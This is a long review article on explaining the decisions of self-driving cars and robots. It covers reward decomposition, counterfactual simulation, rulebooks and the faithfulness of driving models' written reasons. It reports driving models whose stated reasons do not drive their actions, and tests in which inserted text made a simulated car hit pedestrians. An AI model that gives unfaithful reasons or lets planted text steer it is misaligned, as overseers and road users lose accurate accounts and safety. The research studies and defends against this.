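Across the 297 answers, the odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the explanations (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper also describes people as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which overstates the effect. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they grow much faster than the chance of being right when most people are already right.

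The published regression allows a conversion. For a typical participant and question, the logarithm of the odds is 0.75 without explanations when the robot shares the user's priorities. Explanations add 1.34, and a mismatch in priorities subtracts 1.01. In probabilities:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shared the user's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot had other priorities | 44% | 75% |

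The chance of a correct answer therefore rose by a factor of about 1.3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. These are still large gains, and the larger one matters more because, without explanations, people facing a robot with the wrong priorities answered a yes-or-no question correctly slightly less than half the time, yet were about as confident as when the robot's priorities matched theirs.

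Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74). Extra confidence is useful only if it goes with correct answers, and here it mostly did. A combined score, which goes up with confidence in right answers and down with confidence in wrong ones, rose by 1.72 on a scale from −4 to +4.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. The second group got the alternatives, their numbers and the sentences together, while the first group had to find any better route on the map themselves. A plain table of alternatives might have worked as well. The alternatives also come from the robot's own weights, so they may not include the route the user would like best. This may be one reason why a quarter of the answers would still be wrong in the harder case.

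Applying the result to a taxi requires several assumptions. The robot's costs were known exactly, whereas a car estimates its risks from imperfect perception. Participants were assigned priorities in dollars, could use a calculator and had passed a test on applying the prices. A passenger has vaguer priorities and less time. The participants were also experienced online workers in the United States and Canada judging an indoor robot, and no one in the experiment represented the cyclist.

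### Splitting the score into reasons

In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards by trial and error. Many policies trained this way use Q-values to choose between actions. An action's Q-value is the total reward the software expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. This total doesn't show whether a car swerved to save time or to avoid an obstacle. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) therefore train the software to predict a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and these add up to the total.

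The explanation for preferring action *a* to action *b* is then a list of differences, one for each reward type *c*:

Δ_c = Q_c(*a*) − Q_c(*b*)

When the taxi's penalties are written as negative rewards, crossing differs from following by +60 for delay, −10 for risk and −20 for the line. These differences add up to +30, so the taxi crosses. A bar chart can show all three together.

For systems with more than ten reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It consists of two sets of reasons. The positive set is the smallest group of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The negative set is the smallest group of disadvantages that shows why every advantage in the positive set is needed. The total of the negative set must exceed the total of the positive set without its smallest member.

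In the taxi's case, the disadvantages of crossing total 30 points, and the advantage in delay alone outweighs them, so it is the only item in the positive set. Removing it leaves that set empty, so any one disadvantage is enough for the negative set, and the definition selects the largest, which is crossing the line. The resulting explanation is that less delay outweighed crossing the line, which leaves out the 10 points of extra risk. It is true and enough to prove that the planner preferred crossing, but the cyclist would hardly consider it complete. A maker that shortens its explanations this way should still report risk to other people.

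The separate predictions also have to describe what the policy will actually do. An earlier method, HRA, trained each prediction as if all later actions would serve only that prediction's reward. In a small grid world with gold and treasure, a policy trained this way stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold prediction included gold that the policy would collect later, but the policy never collected any. A taxi trained this way might predict its delay as if it would squeeze past every cyclist from then on.

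Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the error by updating every component on the action with the highest combined value. They prove that the components then converge to the correct values when the software can store every value in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the network version came close to the true values in the grid world.

Their most instructive case is a simulated lunar lander. Its designers had added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that speed up learning, for behavior such as approaching the pad and keeping the speed down. Near the ground, the chance of a crash should have dominated the lander's choices, but the decomposition showed that the shaping rewards had almost all the influence. A developer could use the same method to find that a car keeps its distance from cyclists only because of a reward added to speed up training. Juozapaitis and colleagues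 intended their tool for such experts, and the paper reports case studies but no user test.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later systems that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. Combining them is useful because the bars show that delay decided the taxi's choice, but not what on the road made following so slow.

### Simulating other versions of events

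*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system designed for driving that looks for causes on the road by replaying the scene. It goes back to a moment before a manoeuvre and simulates 100 ways events could have unfolded, using a model that gives the probability of each vehicle's next moves. The car makes the manoeuvre in some of these runs and not in others.

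To find the purpose of the manoeuvre, CEMA then compares the average rewards in the runs with and without it, and ranks them from largest to smallest difference. To find the cause, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts from the other vehicles' movements whether the car will make the manoeuvre, and ranks those movements starting with the most predictive. For the taxi, the purpose of crossing would probably be to save time, and the cause would be a cyclist much slower than the taxi.

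In one of the published conversations, a passenger asks why the car did not stop to give way at a junction. The system answers that stopping would have increased the time to the destination. The passenger has to ask about a collision before the system explains that none would have occurred, because the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. The system mentions time first because time differed between the simulated runs. A safety condition that every run satisfies ranks lower because it does not distinguish the runs, even if it is the passenger's first concern.

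CEMA found the same causes as human experts in four driving scenes, and still found the most important ones when the researchers raised the number of vehicles in one scene to 20. Its answers changed little when the researchers made the predictions about other drivers less accurate. In a survey of 200 people, its explanations scored at least as well as the best-rated ones written by other participants. People who had read explanations also reported slightly more trust, but neither rating measures whether an explanation is correct.

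CEMA's explanations depend on the features its designers chose. Its list of possible causes covers acceleration, relative speed, stopping and manoeuvres, and its list of purposes covers comfort-related accelerations, collisions, travel time and reaching the destination. Neither list includes the gap between vehicles, so CEMA could explain why a car overtook a cyclist but not why it left a gap of 0.8 m instead of 1.5 m.

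AXIS, a newer system from the same group, gives a language model a small set of commands for a driving simulator (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). The model can remove or add a vehicle, check what a vehicle was doing at a given moment, or make a vehicle act differently and observe the result. After up to ten rounds, it writes an explanation. In the taxi example, it might remove the cyclist, find that the taxi stays in its lane, then put a car in the oncoming lane to test whether the taxi waits.

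AXIS needs only a simulator that runs the driving policy and lets someone override it, whereas CEMA needs a model that assigns probabilities to other drivers' behaviour. Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes. It raised correctness scores by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale, compared with the same models working without the simulator. It also made the car's goal easier to predict for four of the five models. Predictions of the car's next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

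These results are weaker than they look. Another language model judged the explanations and tended to mark them down for leaving out raw numbers that people may not want. The researchers also reported the best explanation from all the rounds, picked partly by how well it scored for agreement with an expert's answer. No expert's answer would be available when explaining a taxi's decisions to a passenger. The simulations are real evidence about how the policy behaves, but the language model selects which ones to run and how to describe them.

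*Cars that Explain*, an essay on this line of research, argues that any explanation must be faithful. For CEMA and AXIS, that means the simulator must run the version of the driving software that was in the car, because an explanation based on an approximation would describe the approximation instead.

### Naming the rule that decided

A priority order allows a much shorter report, because a single rule settles most comparisons. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two paths by the most important rule each one breaks. The better path is the one for which that rule is less important, or, if the rules rank equally, the one with the smaller breach. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car going too fast to stop crosses a double solid line to avoid hitting an obstacle. The explanation is that avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line.

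Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) built a dialogue system on this principle in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*. Each rule has a priority level and a weight, and the weight matters only when the rule is compared with others on the same level. In the demonstration, a robot shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. The rule against stealing ranks above the rule to bring back everything.

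When the user asks why the robot did not leave with both items, the system constructs the best alternative in which the robot does, and compares it with what the robot actually did. It answers that the robot could have left with both, "but that would have broken more important rules". The user can then ask which rules, what the robot would have done in the alternative, and why that would have been worse. The system also recognises questions with a false premise and requests that were impossible to meet.

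Under the order "risk limit, law, time", the taxi follows the cyclist, and the same template fits. The taxi could have crossed the line and arrived 60 s sooner, but that would have broken a more important rule. This explanation is easy to understand, and it is faithful if the planner uses a priority order. It also omits less than the same explanation of a weighted sum would, because a priority order has no exchange rates. But, like a bare ranking, it leaves out the risk limit.

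Sometimes the rules don't determine the choice. The robot buys the glasses, but the watch would have done equally well, and if asked, the system reports that buying the watch would not have broken more important rules. A taxi whose rulebook didn't rank law against delay would have to give the same kind of answer about crossing. That answer would be useful to an authority because it would show that something outside the published rules settled the matter.

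A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), describes an agent whose rules the user can change in conversation, either for real or hypothetically. An authority could use hypothetical changes to ask what the taxi would have done if avoiding delay had ranked above obeying the law. The authority would presumably not want passengers to be able to change the rules for real.

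Deciding rules become harder to state when outcomes are uncertain. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks compare outcomes that have already happened, whereas a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapts them by giving each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The score of a path τ on rule *r* becomes

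r_risk(τ) = max{ρ_r(τ) − γ_r, 0}

so any risk below the threshold counts as zero. The risk measure could be the average violation, the worst case or something in between.

Wongpiromsarn works through an example in which a car at 54 km/h approaches pedestrians on a pavement. It can keep its speed, slow down gently, brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed and move 1 m sideways. Avoiding collisions ranks first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last. In the example, slowing down may look like an invitation to cross, so the chance that someone steps out rises from 0.1% to 1%, though any impact would be less severe.

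The same ranking can lead the car to choose any of the four manoeuvres. It keeps its speed if it is allowed to accept a 0.1% chance of a collision. If it is not, it brakes hard, or moves sideways if the threshold for leaving its lane allows a metre. It slows gently under a suitable limit on the worst possible impact. "Avoiding collisions came first" would be true of all four cars, so an explanation that names the deciding rule also has to include the risk measure and the thresholds.

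Wongpiromsarn also proves that if another path does better than an optimal path on some rule, the optimal path must have an advantage on a rule that is not less important, in circumstances with a probability above zero. This guarantees a justification for every apparent disadvantage of the optimal path, but not a good one. For example, slowing gently is worse for traffic flow than keeping speed. The formal justification for slowing is that, in the one case in a thousand where a pedestrian steps out regardless, the slower car hits them less hard. That is correct, but it leaves out that slowing made a collision ten times as likely.

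### Policies trained for several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning produces a set of policies, each balancing objectives such as speed and energy use differently, and lets someone pick one. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (2019), an early paper on explaining these policies, uses the same kind of constraint and sentence template as Sukkerd and colleagues. Its explanations also describe what a policy gains and loses in each objective.

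Those totals may not be enough. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies with nearly the same expected values can behave quite differently, and it offers tools for finding such differences among Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose one taxi policy always leaves cyclists a moderate gap, while another usually leaves a wide gap but occasionally passes very close. Their average risk and delay could be equal, in which case a contrastive sentence based on averages would omit a difference that matters to cyclists.

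In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to find out which behaviours produce a policy's balance between objectives. Their method records the policy in action, cuts the recordings into short segments and groups similar ones. It then trains one copy of the policy on all the segments and further copies with a different group left out each time. If leaving out a group improves one objective and worsens another, the behaviour in that group was part of the trade-off. For a taxi, a developer could leave out the close passes to see how much delay they had prevented.

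In a simulated two-legged runner, with speed and energy saving weighted equally, leaving out one group raised the speed score by 34% and cut the energy score by 15%. This makes sense because the group consisted of short, slow hops, but the paper's discussion describes the effect backwards. When speed was weighted more heavily, leaving out any single group changed little.

TREX improves on reward decomposition by linking the numbers to behaviour that people can watch. It loses some faithfulness because it explains a copy of the policy. In the runner's case, the copy scored about 10% lower on speed than the original. Every group also requires another round of training, and Rajapakse and colleagues tested the method only on simulated robots. It suits developers who have time to study a policy, but could not be used to answer a passenger's question during a trip.

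### Access to the planner

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classifies both Sukkerd's contrasts and reward decomposition as "model-agnostic", meaning that they can explain any kind of model. The label understates how much preparation they need. Sukkerd's planner requires designers to describe every quality in a special format, and decomposition requires a separate prediction for each reward. If a finished policy has learned to predict only the total reward, someone has to retrain it or estimate the components afterwards.

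| Method | Access it assumes | What it could report about the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with an alternative | Cost formula, weights and a planner that accepts new constraints | Crossing saved 60 s and added 2 units of risk and a line crossing |
| Reward decomposition | Separate value predictions for each reward | Delay +60, risk −10, line −20 |
| Simulated alternatives | A simulator that runs the driving software and can override it | The taxi waits when a car is in the oncoming lane |
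| Deciding rule | Rules, ranking, thresholds and each option's violations | Under a priority order, following won because crossing breaks the law |
| Retraining without a behaviour | Many recordings of the policy and the means to train copies | How much delay close passes save |

A passenger has none of this access, so the maker has to produce the explanation and the passenger has to trust that it is honest. An approval authority could run simulated alternatives itself if the maker supplied its driving software as a sealed program inside a simulator. To check a sentence such as "the lower risk is not worth the extra time", the authority would also need the weights, or a good estimate of them.

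Simulation and retraining also work for learned policies that have no cost formula or list of rules, because they treat the policy as a black box. But they show only how the policy behaves, not how it reaches its decisions internally.

An investigator can replay a crossing only if the car recorded what it perceived and which software version it was running. Otherwise, an explanation a month later describes what the current software would do in a reconstruction of the scene.

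## Can a learned driving model's stated reasons be believed?

A learned policy may have no explicit line-crossing penalty to show in a bar chart. But developers can train a model to write reasons for its driving, such as "follow the cyclist because the line is solid". A passenger would understand that at once, and an investigator could search a log of such sentences. It is harder to establish whether the sentences are true, because a network can learn to write plausible reasons for a manoeuvre without using them to choose it.

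### How a driving model produces words

The newest example is Alpamayo 2 Super, which the chip company NVIDIA released in August 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and text and outputs text and a path for the car. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), it has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving video with 3.7 million written reasons. The path covers the next 6.4 seconds and comes with a reason, and the model can also name the manoeuvre or answer questions about the scene. NVIDIA says the reasons give insight into why the model made a decision, and uses them in its safety validation. It suggests using the model to teach smaller ones that run in the car.

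An earlier NVIDIA paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), explains how this family of models works. The model receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short reason, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". A second network, the path decoder, then produces the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) notes that LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, can also output commentary with a path.

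*ORION* (2025) describes a model that uses one language network for both answering questions and planning. The network answers three rounds of questions, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. The planner receives a compressed signal from the network rather than the text of those answers. The paper presents the match between ORION's answers and its driving as "surprising interpretability".

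Separate models can also handle driving and explaining. For the thesis *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, Atakishiyev (2024) trained one network to drive in a simulator and another to answer questions about its actions from images of the road. The second network can only use those images to infer why the first one acted. Atakishiyev also showed five traffic scenes to LLaVA, a general-purpose model for images and text. Its explanations seemed correct for ordinary questions, but it gave false explanations in response to adversarial ones. A passenger who asked a leading question might get a different reason for the same manoeuvre.

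### Reasons written after the outcome

Alpamayo learned to write reasons from labelled video clips. For sudden manoeuvres, the labelling starts from a moment about half a second before the car changes what it is doing. Annotators watch the two seconds before that moment and note anything that might matter, such as a cyclist ahead. They then watch what the car did in the next six seconds, choose the matching decision from a fixed list, and write a sentence linking it to the causes they noted. People check or write about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 write the rest, using inputs that include the car's recorded future path.

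Separating the two stages fixes a fault in older datasets, where some reasons cited events that had not happened yet. But the annotators still infer reasons from the outcome, without asking the driver. If a driver stayed behind a cyclist because they were in no hurry, the label would probably cite the cyclist or the solid line. Even a model that learned these labels perfectly would give an observer's reasons, which may differ from the driver's.

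Alpamayo 2 Super can now write such labels itself, and by default it also uses the recorded future path. For clips without one, NVIDIA instructs users to have the model predict a path and then explain it as if the car had driven it, which makes these labels post hoc explanations by design.

Identifying causes from video is hard even for a careful observer. For *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had a language model map which objects were influencing the car in 3,189 driving samples, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the maps. The team then asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models that answered more questions correctly did not predict better paths.

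Good labels would not be enough to make the stated reasons believable either, because the car's path may not depend on them. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes Alpamayo's path decoder as taking in the images, the car's motion, the prompt and the written reason together. Training could therefore leave it relying almost entirely on the images. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some other designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. An image of a cyclist could then produce both the words "slow for the cyclist" and a slower path, without the words affecting the path. Researchers therefore have to intervene to find out whether the words have any effect.

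### Changing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, let a model write its reason and path, then replaced the reason with an edited version. They kept the images and the car's motion the same, had the model produce a new path, and measured the average distance between the two paths. Since any change of wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

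effect of an edit = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

If changing "follow the cyclist" to "pass the cyclist" moves the taxi's path by 0.7 m, and changing it to the paraphrase "stay behind the bike" moves the path by 0.1 m, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6 m. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
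|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA, like Alpamayo, generates its reasoning before the path. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning, and giving ORION a rewritten decision had no more effect than giving it a paraphrase. The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. Meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5, whose path moved 14% to 19% as much under three different ways of changing the stated decision as it did when the cameras were blanked.

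Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are only weakly connected to the driving. Their comparison with blanking the cameras is rather harsh on Alpamayo 1.5, because blanking removes almost everything the car needs, and a safe car should trust its cameras over a sentence that contradicts them. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal to a cyclist. More troublingly, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed the path about as little as rewording it. So in ordinary driving the reason probably adds little to what the decoder already gets from the images, even though a false reason can pull the car off course.

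Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar contrast at Uber's driverless-car laboratory. ORION's text influences its driving, but not through its meaning. In CARLA, the driving simulator that had supplied ORION's training data, they took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run. This shortened the predicted path in 82% of steps, by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, and a string that repeated only the word "depicts" shortened the path in 90% of steps, by 0.85 m.

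Alpamayo 1.5 behaved differently. On an empty road, inserted text about a car ahead made it travel 20 m less over 5.9 seconds, while text telling it to accelerate lengthened its predicted path. The researchers then put an obstacle on the road. The model always stopped without inserted text, but when they inserted text stating that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The text made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane.

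NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar to it and probably made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper bound. They also point out that designers face an awkward choice between text that guides the car, where a mistake can cause a crash, and text that doesn't, which avoids that risk but cannot explain the car's driving.

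### Changing the scene

A true reason should also depend on what is in the scene. If the taxi slows because of a cyclist, removing the cyclist should change both the reason and the speed. Manalu and colleagues tested this with real camera footage. They removed the object a model had cited from every frame, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

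The new reasons no longer cited the missing object, so the models were not just repeating stock phrases. The paths changed less consistently. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 cited a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. With the truck gone, it gave a reason for nudging left, but the path hardly changed. The researchers do not report how often this happened. The change in stated reasons is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that only described its images would stop mentioning the truck too.

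Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo R1. Yu and colleagues report that the pair found the path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reason changed as when it did not. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning, but the result doesn't show that the reason moved the path, because the disturbed inputs could have changed both.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate together in only 4.6%. In one scene with an added cyclist, the model stated that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. A model that the team had trained for consistency got both right in 7.6% of cases. They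 describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes the difference is about five successes versus three. None of the models had been trained on generated images, so the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

### Matching the words to the motion

The simplest test compares a model's stated reason with its path. Manalu and colleagues took every case in which a model's reason committed it to moving left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 cases, slightly less than half.

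That figure probably makes Alpamayo look worse than it is. A car that nudges round a truck and returns to the middle of its lane may end its path on either side of where it started, and a bend in the road moves the endpoint whatever the car does. Yu and colleagues also warn that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They judged 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, with the road layout in view. They set aside 50 reasons as unreliable, mostly because they cited something not in the scene. Among the other 100, the path matched the stated manoeuvre in 74. Many of these were easy cases, such as keeping to a lane or following another car.

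Companies can also train for agreement. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a final round of reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching words to actions, improved consistency by 37%. Foutter and colleagues go further and check the whole chain from the scene to the description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. They make five comparisons along this chain and give each a score *R* of 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if not. The score for the whole output is the product:

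F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

One inconsistency makes F zero, so if each comparison succeeded independently 90% of the time, only 59% of outputs would pass. The team trained a second model, Pinocchio, to make these judgements and used it to reward a driving model. On about 20,000 German scenes, the share of outputs that passed rose from 27.7% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% afterwards. The average path error was 4.32 m, compared with 4.17 m for a model trained only to predict accurate paths.

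Google's Gemini model labeled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. In a check on 100 outputs, though, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the comparison.

Agreement alone does not show that the words caused the motion. In the same experiment, training that rewarded only accurate paths, not the stated reasons, still raised the pass rate from 27.7% to 43.4%. ORION is a clearer case. In Nguyen and colleagues' scenarios, its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its driving 74% to 100% of the time, yet a string of one repeated word could make it brake. Its words and driving apparently agreed because both depended on the same images. Alpamayo 1.5's words did influence its driving, but their agreement was as low as 13%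 as it approached a stopped car, partly because it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down.

In research on language models, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines one kind of faithfulness by consistency and a stronger kind by what happens when someone changes a reasoning step. The stronger kind implies consistency, but a model can be consistent without its output depending causally on its stated reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), a test for language models, therefore requires both consistency and causal influence before it counts reasoning as faithful. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their own score does not establish causal dependence, since a model could pass every comparison and still compute its path without using the text.

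Training for agreement may still strengthen the causal link. In the Uber tests, Alpamayo 1.5, which had this training, responded to inserted text three to five times as strongly as the released version of R1, which did not. Manalu and colleagues treat the training as the only difference between the two models, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, version 1.5 also has a stronger language network and more training data. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the training caused the stronger response.

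### Useful without being faithful

Someone could argue that it doesn't matter much whether a stated reason caused the action. A passenger who wants to know whether the taxi will wait behind the cyclist needs a sentence that predicts what it will do, and a sentence can do that without causing the action. Reasons may also help a model learn. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that improves performance "functional", whether or not it is faithful. When they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, its paths often improved while its reasons stayed the same or got worse.

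Yu and colleagues judged 150 outputs, which offer a fair test of this reply. Only 74 had both a reliable reason and a path that matched it, though the proportion could be higher in everyday driving because the researchers chose the scenes for variety. The reasons were reliable in 40 of 52 cases that involved following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 that involved changing lanes. A passenger could not safely treat such reasons as predictions of what the car will do, especially when it is about to do something unusual.

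The reasons were more useful for flagging unsafe paths. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match their paths, and seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching paths. A developer who inspected only the mismatches would have found seven of the nine unsafe paths, whether or not the reasons influenced the driving. Nine cases is a small sample, one person did most of the labelling for reliability, and automatic versions of the check raised many false alarms. Still, this is good evidence that an unfaithful reason can help catch errors.

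A stated reason is much less useful for deciding what to change or what to expect elsewhere if it did not affect the car's path. Suppose a self-driving taxi waits behind a cyclist, and its stated reason is the solid line on the road. An authority would expect the taxi to overtake where the line is dashed, but that expectation is sound only if the line affected the path. A developer who wanted the taxi to wait less often would also need to know whether to work on how it treats the line or how it treats the cyclist.

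A good enough predictor would also get the dashed line right, but someone would have to test its predictions in altered scenes, such as the same road with a dashed line or without the cyclist. A reason that passed many such tests would identify what the driving depends on in the scene, even if the text played no part in producing the path. That would often be enough for an authority. The experiments with added hazards suggest that current models are far from this standard.

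### The missing price

Even a faithful reason may leave out the trade-off. "I slowed for the cyclist" gives the cause but omits the minute the passenger lost and the legal overtake the car could have made. The planners in the previous section could report such trade-offs because they had scores for the alternatives.

Alpamayo's training labels don't record trade-offs. Each label contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, plus the causes. The listed types of cause are objects, traffic lights, signs, road features, lanes, the route and driving conditions such as weather. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention the passenger's delay, and the format has no field for a manoeuvre the car rejected. Annotators may include only factors that led to the decision, and should prefer the immediate cause to background conditions. These rules keep the sentences short and clear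 by leaving out whatever counted against the decision.

None of the driving models described above outputs a statement of what the car gave up. The closest is Counterfactual VLA, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as proposing a manoeuvre, predicting its outcome, and correcting the proposal if that outcome would be unsafe. A log of those corrections would at least show a rejected option, but rejecting a dangerous manoeuvre is different from choosing between two acceptable ones that burden different people.

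Adding a field to the training labels for what the driver gave up would not be enough. Annotators can see what the driver did, but they would have to guess which alternatives the driver considered and how much each one mattered. Simulating the rejected manoeuvre would give more dependable figures for the delay and the gap to the cyclist, but it would not show whether the model took them into account.

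Alpamayo's list of decisions includes the manoeuvre the taxi would use to pass the cyclist, an "out-of-lane nudge", which is a brief, deliberate crossing of a lane line to leave more room around a hazard. Yu and colleagues had no examples to judge, because Alpamayo 1.5 rarely or never gave a reason for this manoeuvre. They judged ten reasons for speeding up to overtake and found only three reliable. One they rejected was a proposal to nudge left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane.

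## What should passengers be told?

Early experiments on what a car should tell its occupants studied drivers, because someone still had to steer. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 university students drive a 12 km course in a simulator that braked automatically for hazards such as jaywalkers. Just before it braked, one group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), one heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), one heard both in a single sentence, and one heard nothing.

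The students who heard why the car was acting, whether or not they also heard what it was doing, rated it higher for qualities such as intelligence and reliability. Those who heard both felt worst about the drive, on a measure of anxiety, annoyance and frustration. But they drove over the edge of the road least often, 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only what the car was doing. Koo and colleagues suspect that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge of everything, including the steering.

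So the message that people liked least went with the safest driving. This result is not very solid, because only one of the six driving measures, road-edge errors, differed. On that measure, giving a reason alone was no better than silence, although the paper's abstract says that reasons improved driving. The driving result doesn't apply to taxi passengers anyway, because they don't steer. But for them too, liking a message is probably different from benefiting from it, and most later experiments measured how people felt.

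### When an explanation exposes a mistake

A message can be general enough to be correct whatever the car has seen. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested whether such messages make passengers feel safer. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three automated rides of about four to five minutes each, while a voice announced objects on the road and explained the car's actions.

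On one ride the voice was vague. It called vans, motorbikes and bicycles "vehicles", pedestrians "road users", and a traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two rides the voice used specific names, which exposed the car's mistakes. On one of these, 1 of the 22 messages was wrong, such as calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, and the voice might report that a green light was switched off. The car drove safely and obeyed the road rules on all three rides. Participants rated their feelings on a seven-point scale and pressed a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

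| Messages | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Omeiza and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that vague messages would make people feel safer. People felt just as safe with specific messages that were nearly always right. Messages that were wrong about half the time made people more anxious than either of the other kinds.

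The comparison between the first and last rows is more worrying, because the vague voice would have sounded the same if the car had been misreading half of what it saw, and its passengers would presumably have stayed just as calm. One participant said that general words made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, "because it gives a correct explanation".

Each kind of message was paired with a different route, and the ride with vague messages was about a minute longer than the others, so the small differences in the table may not be due to the messages. But the routes can hardly explain why 25 people commented that the half-wrong explanations were implausible.

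Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested errors in a car's explanations with 232 people in the United States, who watched simulated rides of 10 to 30 seconds online. Each person saw nine scenes three times, in random order, and only the explanation changed. It was accurate ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"), gave the wrong reason (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian), or got both the reason and the action wrong ("Merging right" while the car slowed down). The first three rows below are on a scale from 0 to 10.

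| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

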